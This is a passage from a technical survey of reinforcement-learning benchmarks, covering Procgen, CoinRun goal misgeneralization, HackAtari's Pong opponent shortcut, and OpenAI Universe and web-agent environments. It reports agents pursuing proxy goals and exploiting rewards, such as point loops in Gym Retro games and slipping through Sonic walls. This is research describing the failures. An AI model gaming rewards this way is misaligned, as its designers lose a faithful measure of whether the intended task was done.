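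| Hard | 500 | 200 million | about 24 GPU-hours |
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | about 3 GPU-hours |

Agents are then scored on the full distribution of levels, which is so large that training levels hardly ever recur. To combine the games into one figure, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each score $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable score. $R_{\min}$ is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, the same kind of policy that exposed the flaw in SMAC. In CoinRun, this blind policy scores 5 out of 10 because it solves half the levels just by running and jumping. An agent that scores 8 gets a normalized score of $(8-5)/(10-5) = 0.6$.

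Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in every game. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost all of them, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers deliberately recommended 500 levels, too few to close that gap in some games, because generalization begins to appear at about that size and larger experiments would take too much compute to run regularly.

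In many games, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard levels, since skills learned on easy levels help with harder ones. In the CoinRun variant with scattered coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels.

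Another experiment imitated Atari. Every episode began on the same level, and the agent moved to the next one in a fixed order each time it succeeded. Agents became competent on the first several levels of most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". A designer who saw only the training curve would think the agent was learning the game.

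Network size also mattered on Procgen. The small network that many researchers used on Atari almost completely failed to train, while widening the IMPALA network improved both learning speed and generalization. PPO performed much more consistently than Rainbow, even though Rainbow had beaten it on Sonic.

### When the test levels come from somewhere else

Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so a small gap between training and test scores shows only that the agent can handle more levels of the same kind. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) used both generated and human-designed levels for simplified versions of four commercial games.

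In Zelda, an agent trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but on three of the other four it scored lower than an agent that moved at random. An agent trained on four levels scored high on all of them but only 1.91 on the fifth.

Agents trained on generated levels could handle new generated levels, but their performance on human-designed levels varied by game. In Solarfox, they scored similarly on both kinds. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, the best agent won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. One human-designed level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The researchers could not fully explain why the agent failed on the others.

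Held-out levels also can't reveal a shortcut that works on every level the generator makes, such as running right in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right.

### What generated levels cost

A generator can produce unsolvable levels. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable but don't guarantee it. Avoiding unsolvable levels takes rules written for each game. In Jumper, for example, obstacles can't appear next to each other, because they might block the only path. An unsolvable test level slightly lowers every agent's score, and one in a small training set wastes a fixed share of the episodes.

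Levels also vary widely in difficulty. Procgen's mazes range from 3 × 3 squares to 25 × 25, and a blind policy solves half of the mazes in the easy setting. This makes a raw score hard to interpret, but the easy levels are useful in training. When the researchers trained PPO on a single, deliberately hard level in each of eight games, it still scored zero after 200 million steps.

Justesen and colleagues gave their level generator a difficulty setting between 0 and 1 that rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. This produced the 57% win rate in Frogs, where agents trained only on the hardest levels never won. But in Boulderdash the agents kept dying, so the difficulty never got past about 0.2. They practised only on easy levels and did worse on hard ones than agents that had always trained at full difficulty.

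Agents take longer to learn when levels are more varied. The small CoinRun network solved 99% of its training levels when it trained on 100 levels, but 91% when it trained on unlimited levels for the same number of steps. Training on the variant with scattered coins took about 6 billion steps to converge. One run of all 16 Procgen games takes about 384 GPU-hours on the hard setting and 48 on the easy setting, and researchers need several runs to measure how much results vary between runs.

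### A private test on unseen games

According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers of a 2020 competition went beyond new levels and built four new games to evaluate submissions. This is close to what Brockman and colleagues had thought too expensive when they released Gym. Tuning a method to the 16 public games helps on a game its developers haven't seen only if the tuning is useful in general.

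### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, mostly on the easy setting with 200 training levels. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that algorithms such as PPO still show significant differences between training and test scores in all 16 games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) identifies Maze and Heist as the hardest games for generalization, where methods had long done only slightly better than random movement.

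Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, shows why a generalization gap can mislead in such games. After 25 million steps, PPO agents scored 6.94 on Heist's training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, where random actions scored 3.15. The agents did no better than chance on new levels, so the gap of 3.94 doesn't measure how well they generalize. Keshari recommends measuring the score of random actions on both sets of levels, which takes minutes.

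Scores on unseen levels also depend on how the agent picks its actions at test time. PPO's network gives each action a probability, and researchers can draw an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with random draws and 0.60 with the most probable action, while purely random play scored 1.17. An agent that always takes its most probable action may get stuck repeating a failing move, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, the most probable action scored higher. Keshari also examined the code of 12 earlier projects, 11 of which tested on unseen levels. All 11 drew actions at random, nine of them without an explicit choice in the test code.

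Most of these results come from agents with only 8 million training steps, and all of them use one algorithm. Random play is also a weak baseline, because a blind policy can do better. In CoinRun, Keshari's agents scored 5.72, well above random play's 3.28 but only slightly above the blind policy's 5.

Recent attempts to improve generalization fall into several groups:

- **Changing the network.** *Impoola* (2025) adds average pooling, which summarises each visual feature over the whole image. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) redraws the 16 games in more detail and compares input sizes from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels.
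- **Changing the demonstrations.** *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* trains agents to imitate experts who had part of the task hidden from them, so that the agent copies how they search as well as the route they take.
- **Training in a learned simulator.** *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) builds one from a million recorded steps per game on 200 levels, then tests the agent on unseen levels of the real game.
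- **Exploring at test time.** Keshari credits work from 2023 with better Procgen scores from agents that take exploratory actions on new levels.

Hiding information from the agent is not enough to prevent memorisation. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes and showed it only its own position. The agent could not see the walls or the goal, but it still memorised the routes, and it never scored better on new mazes than its untrained network did.

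The protocol has also begun to vary. The original hard setting has 500 training levels and 200 million steps, but *Impoola* describes it as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains on 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard, and reports its main Procgen scores on those same levels. Such scores can show which method learns better, but they can't be compared with held-out Procgen scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps the usual split between training and test levels.

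*JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games to run quickly on graphics cards and includes a system for modifying them, so an agent can train on the ordinary game and then play a changed one. In their CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues mention a similar proposal from 2018, which was to measure generalization with the different game modes that Atari games already had.

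## CoinRun's coin and Pong's opponent: patterns that every training level shares

The agents that solved 98% of unseen CoinRun levels had learned a rule that works on every level the generator makes. Their scores don't show which rule, because the generator always puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that looks for the coin and one that runs to the end earn the same reward, however many new levels they play.

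### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) told the two apart by moving the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place the player could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

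Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but appears to maximise a different reward from the one it trained on. It differs from reward hacking because the reward is correct (10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else), and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it sometimes, so the success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that always moved right and sometimes jumped. They think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one episode, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and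 colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin a little less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and randomising it in more levels helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it on 59% of the randomised levels, it loses only $0.02 \times 0.41$, or about 0.8%, of the available reward in the 2% mixture.

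In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere.

### Two features that always agree

A small example shows why the reward can't separate two goals that always coincide in training. Suppose that an agent estimates reward from two features of the screen. The first, $c$, is 1 when the player touches the coin and 0 otherwise. The second, $w$, is 1 when the player is at the end wall and 0 otherwise. The estimate is a weighted sum:

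$$\hat r = \alpha c + \beta w$$

On every training level, $c$ and $w$ are either both 0, with no reward, or both 1, with a reward of 1. Any weights with $\alpha + \beta = 1$ fit these data perfectly, whether the agent puts all the weight on the coin, all of it on the wall, or splits it between them. A million more levels from the same generator would only repeat these two cases, so they would rule out none of these solutions.

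The choice between them then depends on the learning method. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* that in such linear problems, gradient descent (adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error) finds the solution with the smallest weights if it starts from zero. Now suppose the wall, which is much larger than the coin, gives a signal of 3 instead of 1. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so $\beta$ stays three times as large as $\alpha$. A perfect fit now requires $\alpha + 3\beta = 1$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

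| What the agent sees | True reward | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coin and wall together (training) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Coin without wall | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wall without coin | 0 | 0.9 |

Adding the last two cases to the training data leaves only one solution, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

A real network is far more complicated, but Langosco and colleagues found a similar pattern in theirs. PPO trains a policy together with a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

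When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, even though both had trained on the same levels with the same reward.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues built three more tests from Procgen games. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger region in training helped, but the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large. The 20% range that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

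In the second test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line lay in its way. This is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training levels didn't distinguish between those goals.

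The third test rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Agents can therefore learn a shortcut that doesn't correlate perfectly with reward during training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

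To say that an agent has the wrong goal, researchers need a way to distinguish purposeful behaviour from flailing. Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the agent's path $\tau$. One, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the average probability of that path among agents that each maximise some reward. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the average among arbitrary policies with no goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and

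$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The researchers checked this definition on scripted paths in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position counted as purposeful, and random wandering did not. The calculation takes too much computation in a large environment, so for the Procgen games they inferred the goals from what the agents did.

### Timers and scoreboards

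The inventory display is one example of on-screen information that isn't part of the game world. Song and colleagues found another in the Sonic benchmark, where an agent earns reward for moving right. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. The timer and scoreboard change in step with the agent's progress when a level plays out almost the same way each time.

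The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during ordinary training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real but modest. The rectangle did not hide the background objects, which still moved backwards as Sonic ran forwards.

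Covering a display is a reasonable fix when the player doesn't need the display. If it shows something useful, such as the keys the player holds, the designer could randomise its position instead.

### Pong: following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the agent and a computer opponent move paddles up and down to return a ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) described this pattern as previously unknown, although researchers had trained agents on Pong for more than a decade.

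The discovery came from SCoBots, agents that turn the screen into a list of objects and their relations, then choose actions with a decision tree that people can read. The Pong tree relied on the heights of the two paddles. The opponent's paddle may be a more dependable cue than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

Ordinary networks learned the same shortcut, but it is hard to detect. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) notes that importance maps, which are similar to saliency maps, highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer would conclude that the agent is attending to everything it should. The maps show which parts of the screen matter to a decision but not how the network uses them.

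The better test is to break the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Delfosse and colleagues worked out what each memory cell controls and overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. Pong stores the opponent's height in cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step.

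In the LazyEnemy variation, the opponent stands still after it returns the ball and moves again once the agent has hit the ball back. In simplified form, with `BALL_X` standing for the cell that holds the ball's horizontal position:

```python
class LazyEnemy(gym.Wrapper):
    def step(self, action):
        ale = self.env.unwrapped.ale
        before = ale.getRAM().copy()
        result = self.env.step(action)
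        if ale.getRAM()[BALL_X] > before[BALL_X]:  # ball moving towards the agent
            ale.setRAM(21, int(before[21]))        # put the opponent back
        return result
```

Like sticky actions, this wrapper belongs underneath any frame skipping, or the opponent can move during the skipped frames.

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game for 10 million frames averaged 16.0 on that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. The variation removes the cue but is no harder to learn, since agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start averaged 18.1.

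### Simplified games, agents and people

HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and has since grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used 32 of these variations, covering 17 games, to test agents trained only on the originals, most for 200 million frames. Most of the changes were meant to make the games easier or to alter only their appearance. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars that the chicken has to avoid don't move.

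To check that the changes really were simplifications, the researchers recruited people online. After exclusions, they analysed 128 players, each assigned to one of 15 games. A player practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played one variation for 15. The researchers compared the two scores after subtracting what random play earns on each version:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

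Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, which is about −20.6 on both versions of Pong. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, a change of $(5.6 - 38.6)/38.6$, or −85%. People's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a change of +55%.

The table shows average scores before and after six of the changes. IMPALA is the training system from which CoinRun's larger network came.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
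|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

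People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, though the agents' performance dropped more there. Every type of agent did worse across the full set of variations.

SCoBots and IMPALA held up better than the other agents. SCoBots lost about 20% of their score overall, and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. New colours hardly affected SCoBots and other agents that receive a list of objects, but these agents still failed under most changes to the gameplay. IMPALA stayed above the level of expert players on average, yet it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method may explain its advantage. A larger network is another possibility, but the paper describes PPO's network in two different ways, so it isn't clear whether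 IMPALA's was larger.

The comparison with people is uneven. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to cope, so the results can't show how often agents fail on a typical change. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. People playing Freeway were even told in the instructions that all the cars would be stopped. No comparison group kept playing the original in the final phase, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

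A change that makes a game simpler for a person can also remove the agent's source of reward. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, and without them must climb to the baby kangaroo or collect fruit to score. In the 2024 experiments, PPO scored zero on the version without monkeys even when trained on it. The agent's fall to zero on Kangaroo shows that it had not learned to rescue the baby, but it doesn't show that the agent relied on a misleading cue. The Breakout result is stronger evidence of such reliance, because the new colours did not change the rules or rewards.

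### Environment or learner

Langosco and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the environment. They argue that when the training levels don't determine the goal, misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the learner's built-in preferences happen to match what the designer wants. The coin's fixed position was harmless for CoinRun's original purpose. Cobbe and colleagues wanted a game that existing algorithms could learn almost perfectly, so that they could measure how many training levels this took.

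Different learning algorithms can learn different behavior from the same experience. IMPALA's performance barely changed against the lazy opponent in Pong, while PPO's collapsed. A person seeing CoinRun for the first time would probably guess that the goal is to reach the coin, but that guess relies on knowledge from outside the training levels.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge with an agent called ACE, which watched 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and produced two candidate goals. After a person chose between them, ACE trained on such levels for 100,000 steps and then got the coin on 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued both goals, without the person's choice, got it on 65.42%. These results show that one human answer can help, but ACE also had access to the changed levels. The results are hard to check because the algorithm is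 proprietary.

Another approach changes what training optimises. Ordinary training maximises the average return over levels, and on that measure running past the coin costs almost nothing if misplaced coins are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead minimises the worst regret, which is the gap on any level $\ell$ between the best possible return $R^*(\ell)$ and the policy's own:

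$$\min_\pi \max_\ell \big[R^*(\ell) - R(\pi,\ell)\big]$$

An agent that runs past a misplaced coin loses the whole reward on that level, so the mistake counts under this objective however rare such levels are. The paper proves that ideal training of this kind is robust to goal misgeneralization. Current methods still fail sometimes, though less often than ordinary training. The guarantee also depends on the generator being able to make a level with a misplaced coin, so the environment's designer still has to make sure it can.

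It is debatable whether anything went wrong in Pong. Watching the opponent's paddle is a legitimate way to win the original game, and a different opponent makes it a different game. But people may infer from a score of 18 that an agent can track a moving ball, and tests against the lazy opponent show that it may not be able to.

### Finding the correlation first

A designer can usually break a known correlation easily, by moving the coin on a few per cent of levels, varying the ratio of keys to chests, or changing how the opponent moves. Noticing the correlation is harder. Langosco and colleagues began with a suspicion about the coin, Song and colleagues used saliency maps, and a human-readable decision tree revealed the Pong shortcut.

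The designer of a generated environment can record the generator's choices over a thousand seeds and look for any that never vary or always change together. This would have caught CoinRun's coin, which is always in the same place relative to the end of the level, but not Pong's opponent, because the correlation between its position and the ball's arises during play. To find that kind of pattern, the designer has to log the positions of objects while an agent plays and check which of them predict the position of the object that matters.

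Such a search covers only recorded quantities, and it can turn up several candidates at once. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall" fitted the agents' behaviour equally well until the researchers made the wall permeable. Each candidate needs its own test, in which the designer changes only one cue and compares the scores.

Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to HackAtari's particular changes as the suite becomes popular. A designer can train on some variations and hold out others for testing, as with levels. The held-out set should include different kinds of change, since agents that coped with new colours often failed when the gameplay changed.

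## OpenAI Universe: real software against controllable environments

Procgen can generate any level its designers need, and HackAtari can overwrite a game's memory. OpenAI's Universe gave up this kind of control for realism. It could turn almost any existing program into a Gym environment, including CoastRunners, the boat race that an agent never finished. OpenAI released Universe in December 2016 and replaced it 16 months later.

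### How Universe worked

Each environment ran in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The container displayed the program on a remote desktop through VNC, a standard protocol. The agent received the screen as 1024 × 768 pixels and sent back key presses and mouse movements, and a second connection carried the reward. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), emphasises that this required no access to a program's source code or internals. In principle, Universe could cover spreadsheets and photo editors as well as games.

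OpenAI wanted one agent to practise on many programs and apply that experience to new ones. It modelled Universe on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images on which error rates had fallen from 28% to 3% in six years. Clark (2016), a member of the Universe team, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that the new strategic battleground in AI was environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

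The first release had over 1,000 environments. Most were Flash games, which ran in a web browser, and the rest included Atari games and 80 small browser tasks. Only a few hundred environments had a reward signal, according to OpenAI's documentation. The launch announcement says that 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had one. Most environments were therefore unsuitable for ordinary reinforcement learning, though people could play the games to record demonstrations.

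Because agents used the same interface as people, researchers could record a demonstration by saving the remote desktop's traffic, use human scores as a baseline, and watch an agent by connecting to its desktop during training.

### What realism cost

Unlike an ordinary Gym environment, which waits for the agent's next action, a Universe environment kept running whether or not an action arrived. An agent could not pause to compute, and researchers could not speed up the game to collect experience faster. OpenAI aimed to run 20 environments in parallel from one program, which would collect the usual 38 days of Atari play in about two days. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016), which presented a rival platform, objected that the remote connection lowered the frame rate and lengthened training.

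The connection also delayed the agent's observations and actions. Over the public internet, an observation took about 110 milliseconds to arrive, the agent took 10 milliseconds to choose an action, and the action took another 30 milliseconds to have an effect. Universe's Pong ran at four times normal speed because it kept the standard frame skip of 4 while still showing 60 images a second. The last column of the table converts each delay into frames of the original game.

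| Location of the environment | Reaction time | Pong frames that pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same machine as the agent | 40 ms | 10 |
| Local network | 80 ms | 19 |
| Public internet | 150 ms | 36 |

A delay makes the latest image an incomplete description of the situation. If observations and actions together lag by $d$ steps, the agent's new action takes effect in a state that also depends on the actions already on their way. To choose well, the agent needs to know

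$$(o_{t-d},\; a_{t-d},\; a_{t-d+1},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1})$$

where $o$ is an observation and $a$ an action. With Pong's six actions and a lag of nine steps, there are $6^9$, or about 10 million, possible sequences of pending actions. Many lead to nearly the same state, so the agent doesn't have to learn each one separately, but it still needs a memory of its own recent moves. In Universe, $d$ also fluctuated, so the agent could not be sure which of its actions had already taken effect.

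Rewards were a third difficulty. The Arcade Learning Environment reads the score from the console's memory, but Flash games stored their scores in too many different ways for this. OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score from the screen, which had to handle unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and objects that covered the digits. If the network misreads a score of 1,200 as 7,200 for a single step, the agent receives a reward of 6,000 regardless of its action, then a reward of −6,000 when the reading is correct again. The errors cancel in the undiscounted total, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ they leave a net reward of $6{,}000 - 0.99 \times 6{,}000 = 60$. If the episode ends on the misread step, the agent keeps the full 6,000.

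OpenAI also depended on software it had not written, so it needed permission from rights holders and scripts to click through each game's menus before play could start. Outsiders could not add environments at launch because the tools for doing so were still marked "coming soon", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Capsules in Advanced Game Environments* (2018) criticized Universe for not letting researchers add their own.

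Finally, nobody could repeat a run exactly, because the effect of an action depended on when it arrived, and no seed controlled that timing. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem on DeepMind's real-time platform for Android phones, where an agent that takes unexpectedly long to choose its next action can turn an intended tap into a long press.

### What the starter agent learned

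OpenAI published a sample agent with Universe. The table combines information from the launch announcement and the agent's documentation, OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* (2016). Each worker is a copy of the agent that collects experience in parallel with the others.

| Game | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, directly in the emulator | 16 workers | Solved within 30 minutes |
| Pong, directly in the emulator | 32 workers, larger machine | Solved in 10 minutes |
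| Pong, remote desktop | Agent and game in the same cloud | Solved in under 2 hours |
| Pong, remote desktop | Game in the cloud, agent elsewhere | Agent had difficulty |
| Neon Race, a Flash game | 16 workers | 80% of the maximum score in 1 to 2 hours, 100% in about 12 |

According to the launch announcement, an agent trained for one hour on Pong over the remote desktop scored +17, while human players scored −11. These scores are weak evidence about relative skill because the game ran at four times its normal speed. The announcement puts human reaction time at about 250 milliseconds, and in that time 60 frames of the original game went by, which is one second of normal play.

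These results also don't show that an agent could learn through the general interface. Toyama and colleagues note that no agent of the time could play Atari adequately with unrestricted use of a mouse and keyboard and full-sized images. To demonstrate learning, OpenAI restricted the agent to a fixed set of keys that covered the Atari controls. According to the documentation, the sample agent was tuned for Pong, with no guarantee that it would work on other games.

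OpenAI also tried reinforcement learning on some browser tasks. Several were too hard to explore by trial and error, but agents solved them after learning to imitate recorded human demonstrations.

### Gym Retro: back to emulators

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) explains why the company changed course. It could not get good results from Universe because the environments ran asynchronously and only in real time, and because detecting a game's state from the screen often made them unreliable.

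The replacement, Gym Retro, ran console games in emulators and had grown to over 1,000 games by May 2018. Each game comes with saved starting states and files that specify the memory locations of variables such as the score, how to compute the reward from them, and when an episode ends. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) describes recordings that hold only a starting state and the sequence of button presses, which is enough to recreate the whole game. Universe could not recreate games this way.

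Exact control over the environment did not fix bad rewards. In the games Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, agents looped endlessly to collect points instead of completing the mission, as the boat had in CoastRunners. In one Sonic level, an agent learned to slip through the walls to travel further right.

The games were still hard. The best entry in OpenAI's Sonic contest scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, OpenAI reported in June 2018. The move also abandoned part of Universe's purpose, because old console games contain no websites, email or office software. OpenAI archived the Gym Retro code in May 2026.

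### Recorded websites and synthetic pages

For browser tasks, *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) recorded the traffic between a browser and a website, then replayed it as a reproducible offline approximation of the site. Replaying also kept agents from bothering real companies. OpenAI had already used recordings for its flight-booking task to avoid buying real flights.

In its simplest form, a replay server is a lookup table:

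```python
def answer(request, recording):
    key = (request.method, request.url, request.body)
    return recording.get(key, PAGE_NOT_FOUND)
```

The recording contains responses only to requests made during recording. If it includes an airline search for flights on 2 May, an agent that searches for 3 May gets an error, whereas the real site would show a list of flights. Even a correct action can fail if the site adds the current time to each address, because the new request no longer matches the recorded one. Looser matching solves this but risks returning the wrong page.

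Mini World of Bits, or MiniWoB, used 80 small pages instead of real sites, with tasks such as clicking a particular button or replying to a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI compared it to MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset on which people first try out image classifiers. An expanded version, MiniWoB++, has 125 pages according to *OpenHands* (2024), an open platform for language-model agents. Each page has a built-in reward function, so no network has to read a score. *SeeClick* (2024) explains that a random seed fills in each task's details, giving up to billions of variants, and that researchers customarily test on 50 seeds per task.

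MiniWoB still ran in real time, which *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) says complicated training. The paper also criticises earlier agents for acting directly on the page's underlying structure, the Document Object Model (DOM). Such an agent can press a button that isn't visible on the screen, but it can't perform many tasks that involve clicking or dragging at a particular point. Acting on the DOM is a form of privileged access, like Go-Explore's saved states, and it makes these agents' scores hard to compare with those of agents that use a mouse and keyboard.

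### Working copies and the live web

WebArena, a later benchmark for language-model agents, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites for shopping, discussion, software development and content management, all of which researchers can host themselves. An agent can take any route, because scoring depends only on the result. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for agents that use computers, runs WebArena's sites in containers, as Universe ran its games. A real shop running in a container can answer searches that nobody made in advance, and researchers can restore it to its original state. Without that reset, an order placed by one agent would still be there when the next agent started.

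| Source of the pages | Same start every time | Responds to unexpected actions | Resembles the current web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live website | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded traffic | Yes | No | On the day of recording |
| Self-hosted copy | Yes, after a reset | Yes | For the few kinds of site it includes |
| Synthetic page | Yes, with the same seed | Within a very small page | No |

A live site can change while the task stays the same. Suppose a task asks for the price of the cheapest laptop in an online shop, and the verifier, the program that checks the answer, accepts only 449. If the shop cuts the price to 429, the verifier rejects an agent that reads the page correctly and accepts one that repeats the old price from its training data. If the verifier instead looks up the price on the site when it checks the answer, a new page layout can break the verifier and make every agent fail at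 once. A sudden drop in every agent's score on one task is therefore a reason to check the site before drawing conclusions about the agents.

Some researchers use both kinds of site. *Back to Basics: A Skill-Centric Approach to Generalist Web Agents* (2026) allows agents up to 40 actions on controlled sites and 100 on the live web. It removes actions that would bypass the page, such as web search and running JavaScript. For each action, it saves a screenshot, the page's content and every request and response. These records let researchers see what the site showed the agent, which helps them tell an agent's mistake from a change in the site, although they don't make a live run repeatable.

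### Bad design or missing knowledge

In 2018, OpenAI blamed Universe's problems on its implementation. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on its web agents, gave Patel a different explanation in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the project "way too early". He said an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it would use enormous amounts of computation and learn nothing. Universe's agents lacked the knowledge a neural network gains from training on large amounts of text, and people now build such agents on top of language models.

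A rough calculation supports him for web tasks. A button of 40 × 20 pixels covers about 0.1% of Universe's screen. Suppose a task requires clicking three such buttons in order, and any wrong click means starting again. Random clicking succeeds about once in 950 million attempts, most of which end at the first click. In one of OpenAI's experiments, an agent controlled 32 environments at 5 actions per second in each, or 13.8 million actions a day. At that rate, the first success would take more than two months. An environment that ran ten times faster would reduce this to a week, but a fourth button would multiply it by about a thousand. Better engineering speeds up learning only by a constant factor, while difficulty grows exponentially with the number of correct actions required, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

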